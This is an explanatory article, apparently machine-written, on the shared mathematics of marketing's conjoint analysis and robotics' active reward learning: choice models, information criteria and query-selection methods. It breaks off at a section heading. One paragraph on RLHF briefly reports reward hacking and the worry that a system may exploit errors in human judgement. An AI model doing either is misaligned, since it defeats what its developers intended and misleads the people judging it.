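# Why conjoint analysis and active reward learning rarely cite each other

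## What are conjoint analysis and active reward learning?

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods for estimating how much people value each attribute of a product. Since the 1970s, market researchers have shown people designed combinations of attributes, collected their ratings or choices, and inferred the value of each attribute from them. Active reward learning is a younger method from robotics and machine learning. It uses a person's answers to questions that an algorithm selects to estimate a reward function, a formula that scores how good a machine's behaviour is. The machine then behaves in whatever way scores highest.

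Both methods start from the fact that people cannot easily state their preferences as numbers but can usually look at two things and pick the better one.

### A buyer and a laptop bag

Suppose a company designing a laptop bag wants to know how much extra buyers would pay for a lighter one, since lighter fabric costs more. Asking them directly works badly because, as the textbook chapter *Preference Measurement* explains, people understate what they would pay, partly to avoid seeming careless about price, and tend to rate every attribute as important when they rate them one at a time. A conjoint study instead makes buyers trade weight against price, for example by offering a 1.0 kg bag for $100 and a 1.5 kg bag for $70.

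Each bag is an option. Price and weight are its attributes, and $70 and $100 are two levels of the price attribute. The whole question is a query, which marketers call a choice set or choice task. The company wants to learn the buyer's partworths. A partworth is the utility (value, on an arbitrary scale) that one level of one attribute adds to an option. Toubia, Simester and Hauser (2002), in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, set the partworth of each attribute's least attractive level to zero, and this example does the same. Suppose an imaginary buyer's partworths are 3 for the lower price and 5 for the lower weight. The light, expensive bag then has a utility of 5, and the heavy, cheap one has a utility of 3.

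In general, utility is a weighted sum:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x describes the option (1 if it has the better level, 0 if not, or a measured quantity such as kilograms), and each w is the matching partworth. Because price is one of the attributes, we can convert the sum into money. This buyer gains 3 units from saving $30, so a unit is worth $10. Carrying half a kilogram less is worth 5 units, or $50, and the company charges $30 for it.

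The weighted sum assumes that attributes do not change each other's value. *Preference Measurement* gives the counterexample of a fast processor that is worth more in a laptop with a good screen. A plain sum assigns the extra value to the processor or the screen separately, which misstates the value of both. The usual fix is to treat the pair as a single attribute with more levels.

The bag example is partly real. In *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis*, Dahan, Hauser and colleagues (2002) ran a conjoint study at MIT's business school on a laptop bag that was not yet on sale. They described the bag by its price ($70 or $100) and nine features with two levels each, such as a mobile-phone holder and side pockets. More than 300 respondents each answered sixteen comparison questions, then four more that the researchers held back to test their predictions.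 Afterwards, each respondent got $100 to spend on one of five real bags and kept the change. This step matters because it checks the survey answers against a purchase.

Respondents in that study rated how strongly they preferred one bag to another. In choice-based conjoint, which *Preference Measurement* describes as the commercial default, respondents only choose the option they prefer.

### A user and a robot

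Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered room. Its user wants the coffee soon, but also wants the robot to stay well clear of the furniture and the people. How much delay would the user accept for an extra half-metre of clearance?

The robot shows the user two trajectories, or complete movements from start to finish, and the user picks one. The first takes 9 seconds and stays at least 70 cm from any obstacle. The second takes 6 seconds and comes as close as 20 cm. If the user's reward falls by 1 for every second and rises by 1 for every 10 cm of clearance, the slow trajectory scores −9 + 7 = −2 and the fast one scores −6 + 2 = −4. The slow one is ahead by 2, as the light bag was.

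Roboticists say "feature" where marketers say "attribute", and "reward" where marketers say "utility". A partworth corresponds to a reward weight, the number that multiplies a feature. A weighted sum can score a trajectory just as it scores a bag, even though a trajectory seems far more complicated. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compute a reward at each moment of the movement and add up the results. Because the weights stay constant, the total is the weights times the accumulated features, so a short list of numbers can represent a whole trajectory. In their coffee-carrying task, the features that matter are the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays.

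Active reward learning uses comparisons for much the same reason as conjoint analysis does. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people struggle to demonstrate some behaviours, such as moving a robot arm with many joints or driving aggressively, and to rate numerically how good a movement was. Choosing between two movements is much easier for them.

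### From preferences to answers

The buyer with the partworths above prefers the light bag, but may still click on the other one. People misread, get bored, or weigh things slightly differently from one minute to the next. Response error is the chance that a person's answer departs from their own preference. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) defines preference without error, so a person prefers one trajectory to another exactly when the first has a higher reward, but a model of the person's answers has to allow for error.

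Most work in both fields uses the logit choice model, which marketers took from the economics of discrete choice and roboticists often call the Bradley-Terry model after two statisticians. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility. For two options A and B:

P(A) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility. For the light bag the difference is 2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) is about 0.88, so the buyer picks the preferred bag roughly 88 times in 100. The robot's user, with the same difference, has the same odds. The probability drops to 0.62 at a difference of 0.5, and to 0.5 when there is no difference.

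Doubling every partworth raises the difference to 4 and the probability to 0.98. The same change would appear if the buyer's tastes stayed the same but the buyer answered more consistently. Analysts can't distinguish strong preferences from consistent answers using choices alone, so they have to fix the scale by convention. Conjoint models usually fix the size of the error. Merker and colleagues instead cap the length of the vector of reward weights at 1 and represent the consistency of the answers with separate numbers. Ratios between partworths stay the same as long as one scale applies to all of a person's partworths, so the lighter bag is still worth $50 more.

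The logit model also shows how the company learns from an answer, and why it learns much more from some queries than from others. Suppose the company has narrowed the buyer down to two equally likely types. Both value the lower price at 3, but the first type values the lower weight at 5 and the second at only 1. Offered a light, expensive bag and a heavy, cheap one, the first type picks the light bag with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. If the buyer picks it, the probability that they are the first type rises from 50% to 88%. If the company had instead offered a light, cheap bag and a heavy, expensive one, nearly every buyer of either type would have picked the light, cheap bag, and that answer would have left the probability at about 50%.

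### Fixed and adaptive questions

People can answer only a limited number of these questions well. Dahan and colleagues found that respondents' interest and reliability in web surveys fell quickly after eight to twelve repetitive questions. Yet ten attributes with two levels each allow 1,024 different bags, and more than half a million pairs of bags. The numbers can be even larger in robotics. Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 trajectories for each simulated scene and drew their queries from 30,000 of them, which makes about 450 million possible pairs. Participants in their user study answered ten queries per task.

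In fixed questioning, a researcher chooses all the questions beforehand and gives every respondent the same list. Adaptive questioning uses a respondent's earlier answers to construct the next question, which is what "active" means in active reward learning. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* describes methods in between, which produce several questions at a time and learn from the answers before producing the next batch. The questions in a batch need to be varied as well as informative, because near-duplicates waste the respondent's time.

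In the laptop-bag study, Dahan and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive questions by randomly assigning respondents to one of three questionnaires. The first was fixed, and the second used Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a commercial program that was then the industry standard for adapting questions to the individual. The third used a new adaptive method that tracked which partworths were still consistent with the respondent's answers and chose questions to shrink that set quickly. The new method predicted both the answers to held-back questions and the actual choice of bag more accurately than the other two. The gain cannot come from adaptation alone, since one of the less accurate methods was also adaptive, and the researchers improved predictions further by combining parts of different methods. In robotics, Sadigh and colleagues report that their active method reached the desired reward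 faster in a simulated driving task than methods that did not choose their queries.

### What the estimate is for

To predict demand from partworths, a marketer uses the logit formula to calculate each respondent's probability of choosing each of several products, then averages the probabilities across respondents to forecast each product's share of purchases. The company can therefore forecast demand for bags that do not exist yet. The laptop bag went on sale partly because of the study, and Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003), in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, report that sales of its features were consistent with the conjoint predictions. The method also works for services. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2003), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, had 354 people choose among executive education programmes, four to a question, and a university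 began using the results to help revise its programmes.

A robot chooses the trajectory with the highest learned reward, so mistakes in the reward weights can change how it moves. Merker and colleagues tested this with a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, past a stove and a cat. The robot first learned from demonstrations that ignored one of the hazards, then from ten queries meant to correct this. When the demonstrations had ignored the cat, the best-scoring trajectories from a standard active method still took the knife noticeably closer to the cat than those from the researchers' own method. Their method discards what careless demonstrations seemed to imply and aims its queries at the neglected feature.

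Someone has to list the features before a weighted sum can be learned, and a bad list makes the result worse. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) kept a hand-written list for a driving task and added features that a neural network learned from the same comparisons. The combined features predicted people's choices better than the hand-written ones alone. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) uses a neural network for the whole reward function of a robot that moves among people.

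Such networks are now best known from language models, where a reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to score a model's outputs. It is the central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to obtain as much reward as possible, and ordinarily a programmer has to write down what earns the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this goes wrong because success is hard to define and systems find loopholes that earn a high score without doing what the programmer intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In RLHF, people compare outputs instead, a reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores, and the language model trains against those scores. Kaufmann and colleagues credit RLHF with a decisive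 role in steering language models toward human objectives, but also note the worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. Many RLHF projects do not select their comparisons actively. Researchers are still studying whether active selection is worthwhile, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares it with random selection for learned reward models on twelve standard control tasks.

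The laptop bag study and the coffee-carrying robot study both come from MIT, 24 years apart. In both, the researchers describe options by a handful of features, assume that a weighted sum of those features captures what a person wants, and try to find the weights before the person tires of answering. Merker and colleagues list 33 references, including Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper on paired comparisons, but none on conjoint analysis. This is typical of the two fields, which seldom cite each other even though they work on nearly the same problem.

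## What choice theory and experimental design do the two fields share?

Conjoint analysis and active reward learning share a formula for how people choose and a theory of which questions are worth asking. Most of this mathematics is older than either field. Psychologists, statisticians and economists worked out the formula between 1927 and 1974, and statisticians developed the theory of informative experiments mainly in the 1950s. Marketing researchers and roboticists could therefore reach the same equations without reading each other's work. There is a record of who borrowed some of these ideas from whom, but for others the only evidence of a common source is that the equations match, which is much weaker evidence.

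### From Thurstone to the ratio rule

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone was looking for laws of how people compare stimuli. He proposed that a stimulus makes a slightly different impression each time, and that a person comparing two stimuli picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. Suppose the impressions of A and B vary independently around the averages v(A) and v(B), following the bell-shaped normal distribution. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, gives the resulting probability of choosing A:

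P(A) = Φ((v(A) − v(B)) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ reflects the size of the fluctuations. Statisticians call this the probit model. The economist Daniel McFadden explains that it appealed to economists because one person with fluctuating tastes produces the same choice probabilities as a random draw from a population whose members have different but fixed tastes. Economists can therefore accept random-looking choices while still assuming that each person maximises a utility.

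At the urging of the economist Henry Schultz, Thurstone also applied his ideas to consumer demand in an experiment that used hypothetical choices. He presented it to the Econometric Society in the early 1930s. Economists dismissed it, partly because the choices were hypothetical, and none took part when marketers began using conjoint analysis decades later.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model of paired comparisons. They gave each item a positive strength and set the probability of choosing A over B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If strength is the exponential of utility, this is the logit choice model for two options.

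R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, reached the same ratio in 1959 for sets of any size. He started from an axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives: the odds of choosing A over B stay the same when other options become available. The ratio follows in a few steps, provided every option has some chance of being picked:

1. Take any option Z as a benchmark. Let v(A) be the odds of choosing A over Z when only those two are available. The benchmark's own value, v(Z), is 1.
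2. By the axiom, the odds are the same in a larger set S, so P(A from S) = v(A) × P(Z from S).
3. The probabilities of all the options in S add up to 1, so P(Z from S) = 1 / Σv(j), where the sum runs over every option j in S.
4. Therefore P(A from S) = v(A) / Σv(j).

Choosing another benchmark would multiply every v by the same constant, which cancels in the ratio. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes, uses this derivation and then takes logarithms. With U(A) = ln v(A), the ratio becomes exp(U(A)) / Σexp(U(j)), the logit formula.

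The imaginary buyer of laptop bags had a utility of 5 for the light, expensive bag and 3 for the heavy, cheap one, so the odds of choosing the light bag over the heavy one are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. If the company adds a third bag with a utility of 4, the probabilities become 0.67 for the light bag, 0.24 for the new one and 0.09 for the heavy one. The light bag loses some buyers, but the odds between the original two are still 7.4 to 1.

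The axiom fails when some options are near-copies of each other. McFadden's example is a choice between a pony and a bicycle, which people on average like equally. If we add a second bicycle that differs only in colour, about half the people should still choose the pony, and the other half should split between the bicycles. Luce's rule instead predicts that a third of people will choose each option. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out this kind of failure in 1960, a year after Luce's book. The failure matters to marketers because shops sell many similar products.

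### Utility plus random error

Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block brought Thurstone's and Luce's results into economics in 1960. They proved that every model obeying Luce's ratio gives the same probabilities as some model of utility plus random error, but their proof did not give the distribution of the errors. McFadden supplied a practical version in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper that later authors usually cite by its 1974 publication date.

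The model treats the utility of option j as the sum of V(j), which depends on the attributes the researcher has measured, and an error ε(j), which covers everything else. The errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below e is exp(−exp(−e)). Its density looks much like the normal curve but is slightly skewed. The person chooses the option with the highest utility.

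Suppose option A's error happens to be e. A then wins if every other option j has an error below V(A) − V(j) + e. Multiplying the probabilities of those events by the density of e, and adding up over all possible values of e, gives

P(A) = ∫ exp(−e) × exp(−exp(−e) × S) de, where S = Σ exp(V(j) − V(A))

The sum S runs over all the options including A. Substituting t = exp(−e) turns the integral into ∫ exp(−tS) dt from zero to infinity, which equals 1/S. Hence

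P(A) = exp(V(A)) / Σ exp(V(j))

This is Luce's ratio again, derived from utility maximisation. McFadden also reports the converse: if the errors are independent and all follow one distribution, only this distribution yields the ratio. (He called it the Weibull distribution in 1976, a name that statisticians now give to a different curve.)

The case for Gumbel errors over Thurstone's normal ones was largely computational. With normal errors and more than two options, the choice probabilities have no simple formula, and McFadden judged in 1976 that the calculation was impractical for ordinary fitting programs with more than four options. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, argue that the normal distribution delayed practical models of choice among several options. Both fields' use of the logit model today is therefore poor evidence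 that human errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

McFadden's derivation, unlike Luce's axiom, relates the scale of the estimated weights to the errors: the scale is inversely proportional to their spread. Choices alone cannot determine this scale. In 1990 Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa used this relationship to test whether people's survey answers and real choices come from the same tastes. If they do, the two sets of weights should differ only by a multiplier. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa could not reject that hypothesis in two data sets on travel between Dutch cities, and Louviere and colleagues report that dozens of later tests have generally found it to be a close approximation. Roboticists often include the same multiplier in the formula as a "rationality" coefficient, with higher values for people who answer more consistently.

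This part of the history is well documented. McFadden wrote in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. In his 1976 survey, he also described how economists who began to study such choices came to "rediscover or translate models and methods" from psychology and statistics. Economists had therefore already reinvented part of choice theory before conjoint researchers adopted it.

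### Conjoint measurement, a theory without error

The name "conjoint analysis" comes from a different theory, conjoint measurement, which Luce also helped develop. He and the statistician John Tukey published it in 1964, and Debreu had found parts of it independently in 1960. Luce and Tukey gave conditions under which a ranking of combinations is enough to give each attribute a numerical scale. If the ranking meets them, each level of each attribute can be assigned a number so that adding the numbers across attributes reproduces the ranking. These sums are the additive utility that marketers later divided into partworths.

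One condition requires that a buyer who prefers a light bag to a heavy one at $70 also does so at $100. Another, double cancellation, involves three levels of each attribute. Suppose a buyer makes two judgements:

- a light bag at $85 is better than a medium one at $70;
- a medium bag at $100 is better than a heavy one at $85.

The step from medium to light is then worth more than the first $15, and the step from heavy to medium more than the next $15. If the values add up, the buyer must also prefer a light bag at $100 to a heavy one at $70. If the buyer does not, their utility cannot be additive.

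Conjoint measurement concerns error-free rankings and has no probabilities in it. A buyer who misreads one card can violate an axiom, and the theory provides no way to tell that mistake from a real departure from additivity. Louviere and colleagues note that real people's rankings generally violate at least one axiom, which leaves researchers to decide how many violations are too many. Conjoint measurement is easy to confuse with Luce's other contribution, the choice axiom, but only the choice axiom concerns probabilities and leads to the logit formula.

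According to Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint analysis programs, the marketing professor Paul Green realised just before 1970 that Luce and Tukey's article might help explain how buyers make complicated purchases. He and Vithala Rao published the founding paper in 1971 and borrowed the term "conjoint measurement" for its title. Practitioners quickly changed the method. They showed people a fraction of the possible combinations, collected ratings instead of rankings, estimated partworths by regression and used these in simulators that predicted market shares.

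Louviere and colleagues argue that very little of the original theory survived these changes, and that choice experiments, which rest on random utility, should not be called "conjoint" at all. Their historical case is persuasive, since choice-based conjoint descends from Thurstone and McFadden, not from Luce and Tukey. They also argue that without random utility, conjoint estimates have no sound theoretical link to behaviour in real markets. That may be true of the theory, but ratings can still predict behaviour. Dahan and colleagues used ratings from their laptop-bag study to predict which real bag people would take. The name has also survived, including in McFadden's own work. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) has "choice-based conjoint analysis" in its subtitle.

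The close relative of active reward learning is choice-based conjoint, which includes both additive utility and unreliable answers. A roboticist who looked up Luce and Tukey would find additive utility but nothing about unreliable answers.

### Fisher information and D-efficiency

Once a model assigns probabilities to answers, a researcher can calculate how much a question will help before anyone answers it. The usual tool is Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the researcher can estimate the unknown weights from answers to a set of questions.

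Take a query with two options. Let d be the list of differences between their features, and p the probability that the person picks A. Set y to 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. Under the logit model, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is (y − p)d. Fisher information is the average of the slope multiplied by its own transpose:

I(w) = p(1 − p) d dᵀ

In a logit model with more than two options, the Fisher information from one choice is Σ p(j) (x(j) − x̄)(x(j) − x̄)ᵀ, where p(j) is the probability of choosing option j, x(j) is that option's feature list, and x̄ is the average of the feature lists weighted by those probabilities.

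The factor p(1 − p) depends on how predictable the answer is. It peaks at 0.25 when both answers are equally likely, and falls to 0.105 when one answer has a probability of 0.88 and to 0.018 when it has a probability of 0.98. The matrix d dᵀ shows which weights the question tests. A question about two bags that differ only in price provides no information about the value of lightness, however uncertain the answer.

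Information from separate answers adds up, and the inverse of the total information matrix approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. Researchers need a single number to compare whole questionnaires, and they most often base it on the determinant of the information matrix. The volume of the confidence region around the estimates is proportional to one over the square root of this determinant. D-efficiency is a score based on the determinant, usually its nth root for n weights, which makes it easier to compare questionnaires about different numbers of attributes.

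Suppose the company asks the imaginary buyer two questions, and the buyer's partworths are 3 for the lower price and 5 for the lower weight. The first question offers a light, expensive bag against a heavy, cheap one, and their utilities differ by 2. If the second question offers a light, cheap bag against a heavy, expensive one, the utilities differ by 8, so the answer is almost certain and the determinant is only about 0.00014. If the second question instead offers two equally heavy bags at different prices, the utilities differ by 3 and the determinant is about 0.0047. This is 34 times larger, which makes the confidence region nearly six times smaller.

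This calculation used the partworths that the company is trying to find. Ordinary linear regression, which early conjoint analysts applied to ratings, doesn't have this problem because its information matrix depends only on the questions. In a choice model, the matrix also depends on p, which depends on the weights. The researcher therefore has to guess the weights, average over a range of plausible ones, or revise the questions as answers come in. Both fields use adaptive questioning to deal with this circularity.

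The theory of D-optimal designs, which maximise the determinant, owes most to the statisticians Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz. They treated a design as the proportion of observations to take at each point, such as 30% at one and 70% at another, which made the problem much easier than choosing whole numbers of observations. Their 1960 equivalence theorem for linear models showed that the D-optimal design is also the one that minimises the largest prediction variance. At the optimum, that variance, suitably scaled, equals the number of unknown weights, so a researcher can check whether a proposed design is optimal. For fitting a straight line over a fixed range, for example, the D-optimal design puts half the observations at each end.

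Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, reviewed this work and treated the choice of an experiment as a decision like any other. One of their examples comes from toxicology. A University of Minnesota laboratory had run 54 similar experiments to find the dose of a drug that kills half the mice. It usually gave each of six equally spaced doses to ten mice and fitted a logistic curve to the deaths. A pairwise choice follows the same curve, with the difference in utility in place of the dose. The laboratory had picked its doses for convenience, and Chaloner and Verdinelli point out that the earlier results could have guided the later experiments. In 1995 they knew of only one real scientific experiment that researchers had formally designed in advance by Bayesian methods, which start from a probability distribution over the unknowns and update it with data.

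### Lindley's measure of information

The statistician Dennis Lindley laid the foundation for the Bayesian approach in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which adapted Claude Shannon's measure of information in communication to scientific experiments. Lindley's measure starts from a prior, a probability distribution expressing what the researcher knows before the experiment. An experiment's value is how much it is expected to reduce the uncertainty in that distribution.

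For a single query, this is the expected information gain:

Gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)] = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is Shannon's entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin. E is an average over what the researcher does not yet know. The first version is the uncertainty about the weights before the answer minus the expected uncertainty after it. The second gives the same number because, on average, learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the weights as much as learning the weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer. The second version is usually easier to calculate, since there may be dozens of weights but only two possible answers.

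The company in the earlier example has narrowed a buyer down to two equally likely types. Both value the lower price at 3, but one values lightness at 5 and the other at 1. If the company offers a light, expensive bag against a heavy, cheap one, it considers both answers equally likely, so H(answer) is 1 bit. Each type gives its own preferred answer 88% of the time, so the average uncertainty about the answer once the type is known is 0.53 bits, and the gain is 0.47 bits. Offering a light, cheap bag against a heavy, expensive one gains only 0.008 bits, about a sixtieth as much.

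The second term matters as much as the first. Two identical bags also make both answers equally likely, but a buyer of either type would be guessing, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

Lindley meant his measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", but a company choosing a product or a robot choosing a path has to make a decision. Chaloner and Verdinelli warn that the best design for estimating weights is not necessarily the best for making predictions.

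### When the two criteria agree

D-efficiency and expected information gain look unrelated, since one uses a determinant and the other an entropy. The normal distribution connects them. If the uncertainty about n weights is normal with covariance matrix Σ, its entropy is

H = ½ log((2πe)ⁿ det Σ)

A question can change only the det Σ term, so lowering the entropy means lowering the determinant of the covariance or, equivalently, raising the determinant of its inverse, the precision matrix.

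In linear regression with normal errors and a normal prior, the agreement is exact. Write R for the precision of the prior and X for the table of questions, with the error variance set to 1. After the answers, the precision is R + XᵀX whatever the answers turn out to be, so the expected information gain is

½ log det(R + XᵀX) − ½ log det R

Since R is fixed, maximising Lindley's measure means maximising the determinant, which Chaloner and Verdinelli call Bayes D-optimality. The connection dates from soon after Lindley's paper, when Stone (1959) applied an information measure to normal regression experiments in *Application of a Measure of Information to the Design and Comparison*. Chaloner and Verdinelli list that work among those that followed Lindley's suggestion.

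For choices the agreement is only approximate. The posterior, the distribution of the weights after the answers, is not normal, and its precision depends on the unknown weights. But once a person has answered enough questions, the posterior usually settles into a narrow, roughly normal peak. Its precision is then close to R plus the Fisher information of all the questions. The expected gain is approximately the average, over plausible weights, of

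½ log det(R + ΣI(w)) − ½ log det R

where ΣI(w) adds up the Fisher information of the separate questions. As the answers accumulate, R matters less, and what remains is the log determinant of the Fisher information, the quantity behind D-efficiency.

Adding one pairwise query to what is already known gives a shorter formula. If C is the current covariance matrix of the weights, then in bits

Gain ≈ ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p) dᵀCd)

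The term dᵀCd is the variance of the utility difference between the two options. It measures how unsure the researcher is about which option the person prefers and by how much. A good question is therefore one where this variance is large and the answer is hard to predict.

The two-type buyer is a hard test for the formula because a distribution with two possible values is nothing like a bell curve. The value of lightness has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. When the choice is between the light, expensive bag and the heavy, cheap one, the expected utility difference is zero, so p is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.50 bits. The exact figure was 0.47. For the question whose answer is nearly certain, the formula gives 0.007 bits, compared with an exact 0.008.

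That agreement is partly luck. If the two types valued lightness at 13 and −7, the mean would still be 3, but the variance would be 100 and the formula would give 2.35 bits, more than the one bit that an answer with two possible values can carry. The approximation is least trustworthy in the first few questions, when the researcher knows little. This is a problem for robotics studies such as the coffee-carrying one, which uses ten queries per task.

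### How marketing received them

Green and Rao gave marketing its additive utility in 1971, but the theory of random choice came separately. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth published a method for simulated choice experiments, which applied the logit model to choices from sets of products that the researcher had designed. In 1986 McFadden wrote an article for marketers in *Marketing Science* on how to apply choice models to conjoint data. Louviere and colleagues say it already raised many of their objections to conjoint measurement. This was borrowing in the full sense, because economists and marketers worked on the same problems and read each other's work.

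Conjoint analysis was slower to adopt design theory. Most early conjoint studies used orthogonal arrays, standard tables of combinations in which the attributes vary independently. Louviere and colleagues criticise the small arrays usually chosen, because they require researchers to assume that utility is additive without being able to test that assumption. An orthogonal array may also contain absurd products, or may not exist at a practical size for the attributes being studied.

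In 1994 Warren Kuhfeld, Randall Tobias and Mark Garratt recommended D-efficient designs for both conjoint and discrete-choice studies and showed how a computer could search for them. Researchers could then give up a little independence between the attributes to get a questionnaire that fitted their problem. The criterion and its name came from the optimal-design tradition of Kiefer and Wolfowitz.

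Lindley's measure entered marketing later, with adaptive questioning. In 2011, Daria Dzyabura and John Hauser studied questions that maximise the reduction in entropy for buyers who follow simple rules of thumb instead of adding up partworths. Machine-learning researchers had by then used the same criterion for almost twenty years.

### How machine learning received them

In 1992 the physicist David MacKay proposed using expected information gain to choose training data for neural networks. He approximated the posterior by a normal distribution and got a formula of the same form as the one-query formula above. His formula favours measurements where the network's predictions are most uncertain. In 2011 Neil Houlsby and colleagues applied expected information gain to preferences. They used the second version of Lindley's measure, which requires only the entropy of the answers, and represented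 utility by a flexible curve instead of a weighted sum. Their choice model was the probit, which goes back to Thurstone.

*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) credits Lindley with the objective and MacKay with its use in active learning. This shows that Lindley came first, but MacKay may have reached the idea independently, since anyone who knows Shannon's entropy and Bayes' rule could derive the same quantity.

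The choice formula reached machine learning under several names, which suggest different origins. "Bradley-Terry" points to the statistics of paired comparisons, and papers that use the name and cite the 1952 article, as Merker and colleagues do, make the source clear. "Boltzmann-rational" points to physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann's distribution gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy. That distribution also divides an exponential by a sum of exponentials, but its derivation concerns heat rather than preferences, so its mathematical similarity to Luce's rule is not evidence of borrowing.

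Pallone and colleagues are operations researchers who drew on both literatures, citing Green's work on conjoint analysis and the adaptive methods of Toubia and colleagues alongside MacKay and Houlsby. They use Lindley's criterion but replace the logit model of error with one in which a person has a true preferred option and noise garbles the answer with a probability that does not depend on how close the options are. They prove that an answer then gives as much information about the weights as about the true preference. So when all errors are equally likely, the best pairwise question splits the probability equally between weights that favour one option and weights that favour the other. Under certain conditions, repeatedly asking the best next question is also the best plan for the whole interview.

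The logit model can rank the same questions very differently. Two bags might differ only slightly, with half of the probability favouring each. For Pallone and colleagues, a choice between them is an ideal question because the size of the difference is irrelevant. Under the logit model, nearly everyone would answer it at random, so the expected information gain would be close to zero.

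## How similar are their methods for choosing the next question?

Toubia and colleagues published the final form of their polyhedral method for choice-based conjoint analysis in 2004, and Sadigh and colleagues applied the volume-removal method to robots in 2017. The two methods have almost the same aim, which is to find the question whose answer should rule out the most possibilities. When a question has two options, their objectives rank all the candidate questions in the same order. The methods differ in how they treat mistaken answers, in the direction of their cuts and in how they construct the options.

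### Cutting a polyhedron

Suppose the laptop-bag company measures partworths in dollars and wants to know how much a buyer values a lighter bag and a mobile-phone holder. The buyer's earlier answers have narrowed the value of lightness to between $0 and $80, and the value of the holder to between $20 and $40. On a graph with one value on each axis, the remaining possibilities form a rectangle 80 wide and 20 high, with an area of 1,600. With more attributes, the region becomes a polyhedron, a flat-sided solid with as many dimensions as there are unknown partworths.

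The company now offers a light bag for $40 more than an otherwise identical heavy one. A buyer who never makes mistakes picks the light bag if lightness is worth more than $40 to them. Either answer therefore lets the company discard the half of the rectangle that contradicts it.

Toubia and colleagues give four criteria for a good question:

- Nondominance: neither option should beat the other on every attribute, since everyone would then choose the better one and the region would stay the same size.
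- Feasibility: the cut should pass through the current region, so that every possible answer removes part of it.
- Choice balance: given the answers so far, the buyer should be equally likely to pick each option.
- Symmetry: the remaining region should be compact, not long and thin.

Symmetry matters because many questions can be equally well balanced. Offering the phone holder for $30 also cuts the rectangle in half, but it leaves a strip 80 wide and 10 high, so the company knows no more about lightness than before. The question about lightness leaves a region 40 wide and 20 high. Both regions have an area of 800, but the largest remaining uncertainty is $80 in the first and $40 in the second. Toubia and colleagues therefore cut across the region's longest axis.

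Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the centre of the region and its longest axis.
2. Find the two points where that axis meets the boundary. Each point is a complete set of partworths, so the two points represent two very different buyers who could both have given all the answers so far.
3. For each of these imaginary buyers, find the product they would like best within a budget. These two products make up the next question.

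Finding the longest line through a polyhedron with many dimensions would keep the respondent waiting too long, so Toubia and colleagues approximate the polyhedron by an ellipsoid, whose axes are easy to calculate. They centre it on the point that maximises the geometric mean of the distances to the polyhedron's sides.

The budget in the last step stops both imaginary buyers from choosing the best level of every feature. Toubia and colleagues price each feature according to its partworth at the centre of the region, so a buyer at the centre would find the two products about equally good, and the cut passes close to the centre. Most other buyers in the region would clearly prefer one of them, which is how the paper distinguishes choice balance from utility balance.

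A question can have more than two options. To offer four, the algorithm takes the two longest axes and finds a product for each of their four endpoints. Choosing one product over the other three makes three cuts at once.

### Removing volume from a distribution

Sadigh and colleagues represent what the robot knows as a probability distribution over reward weights instead of a region with sharp edges. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the method compactly. It starts with a prior over weight vectors no longer than 1, which fixes the scale. (Toubia and colleagues fix it by making the partworths add up to 100.) The robot then repeats four steps:

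1. Draw a large sample of weight vectors from the current distribution.
2. Search for the pair of trajectories that would remove the most volume.
3. Show the pair to the user and record the choice.
4. Multiply the probability of each weight vector by the logit probability that a person with those weights would have made that choice.

"Volume" means the total probability before rescaling to 1. Suppose the robot predicts that the user will pick trajectory A with probability 0.8. The multiplication in the last step then removes 0.2 of the volume if the user picks A and 0.8 if the user picks B. The 2017 method scores a question by the smaller of the two possible removals, so this one scores 0.2. If the robot predicts a probability of 0.5 for each trajectory, the question scores 0.5, the highest possible score.

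### The same objective

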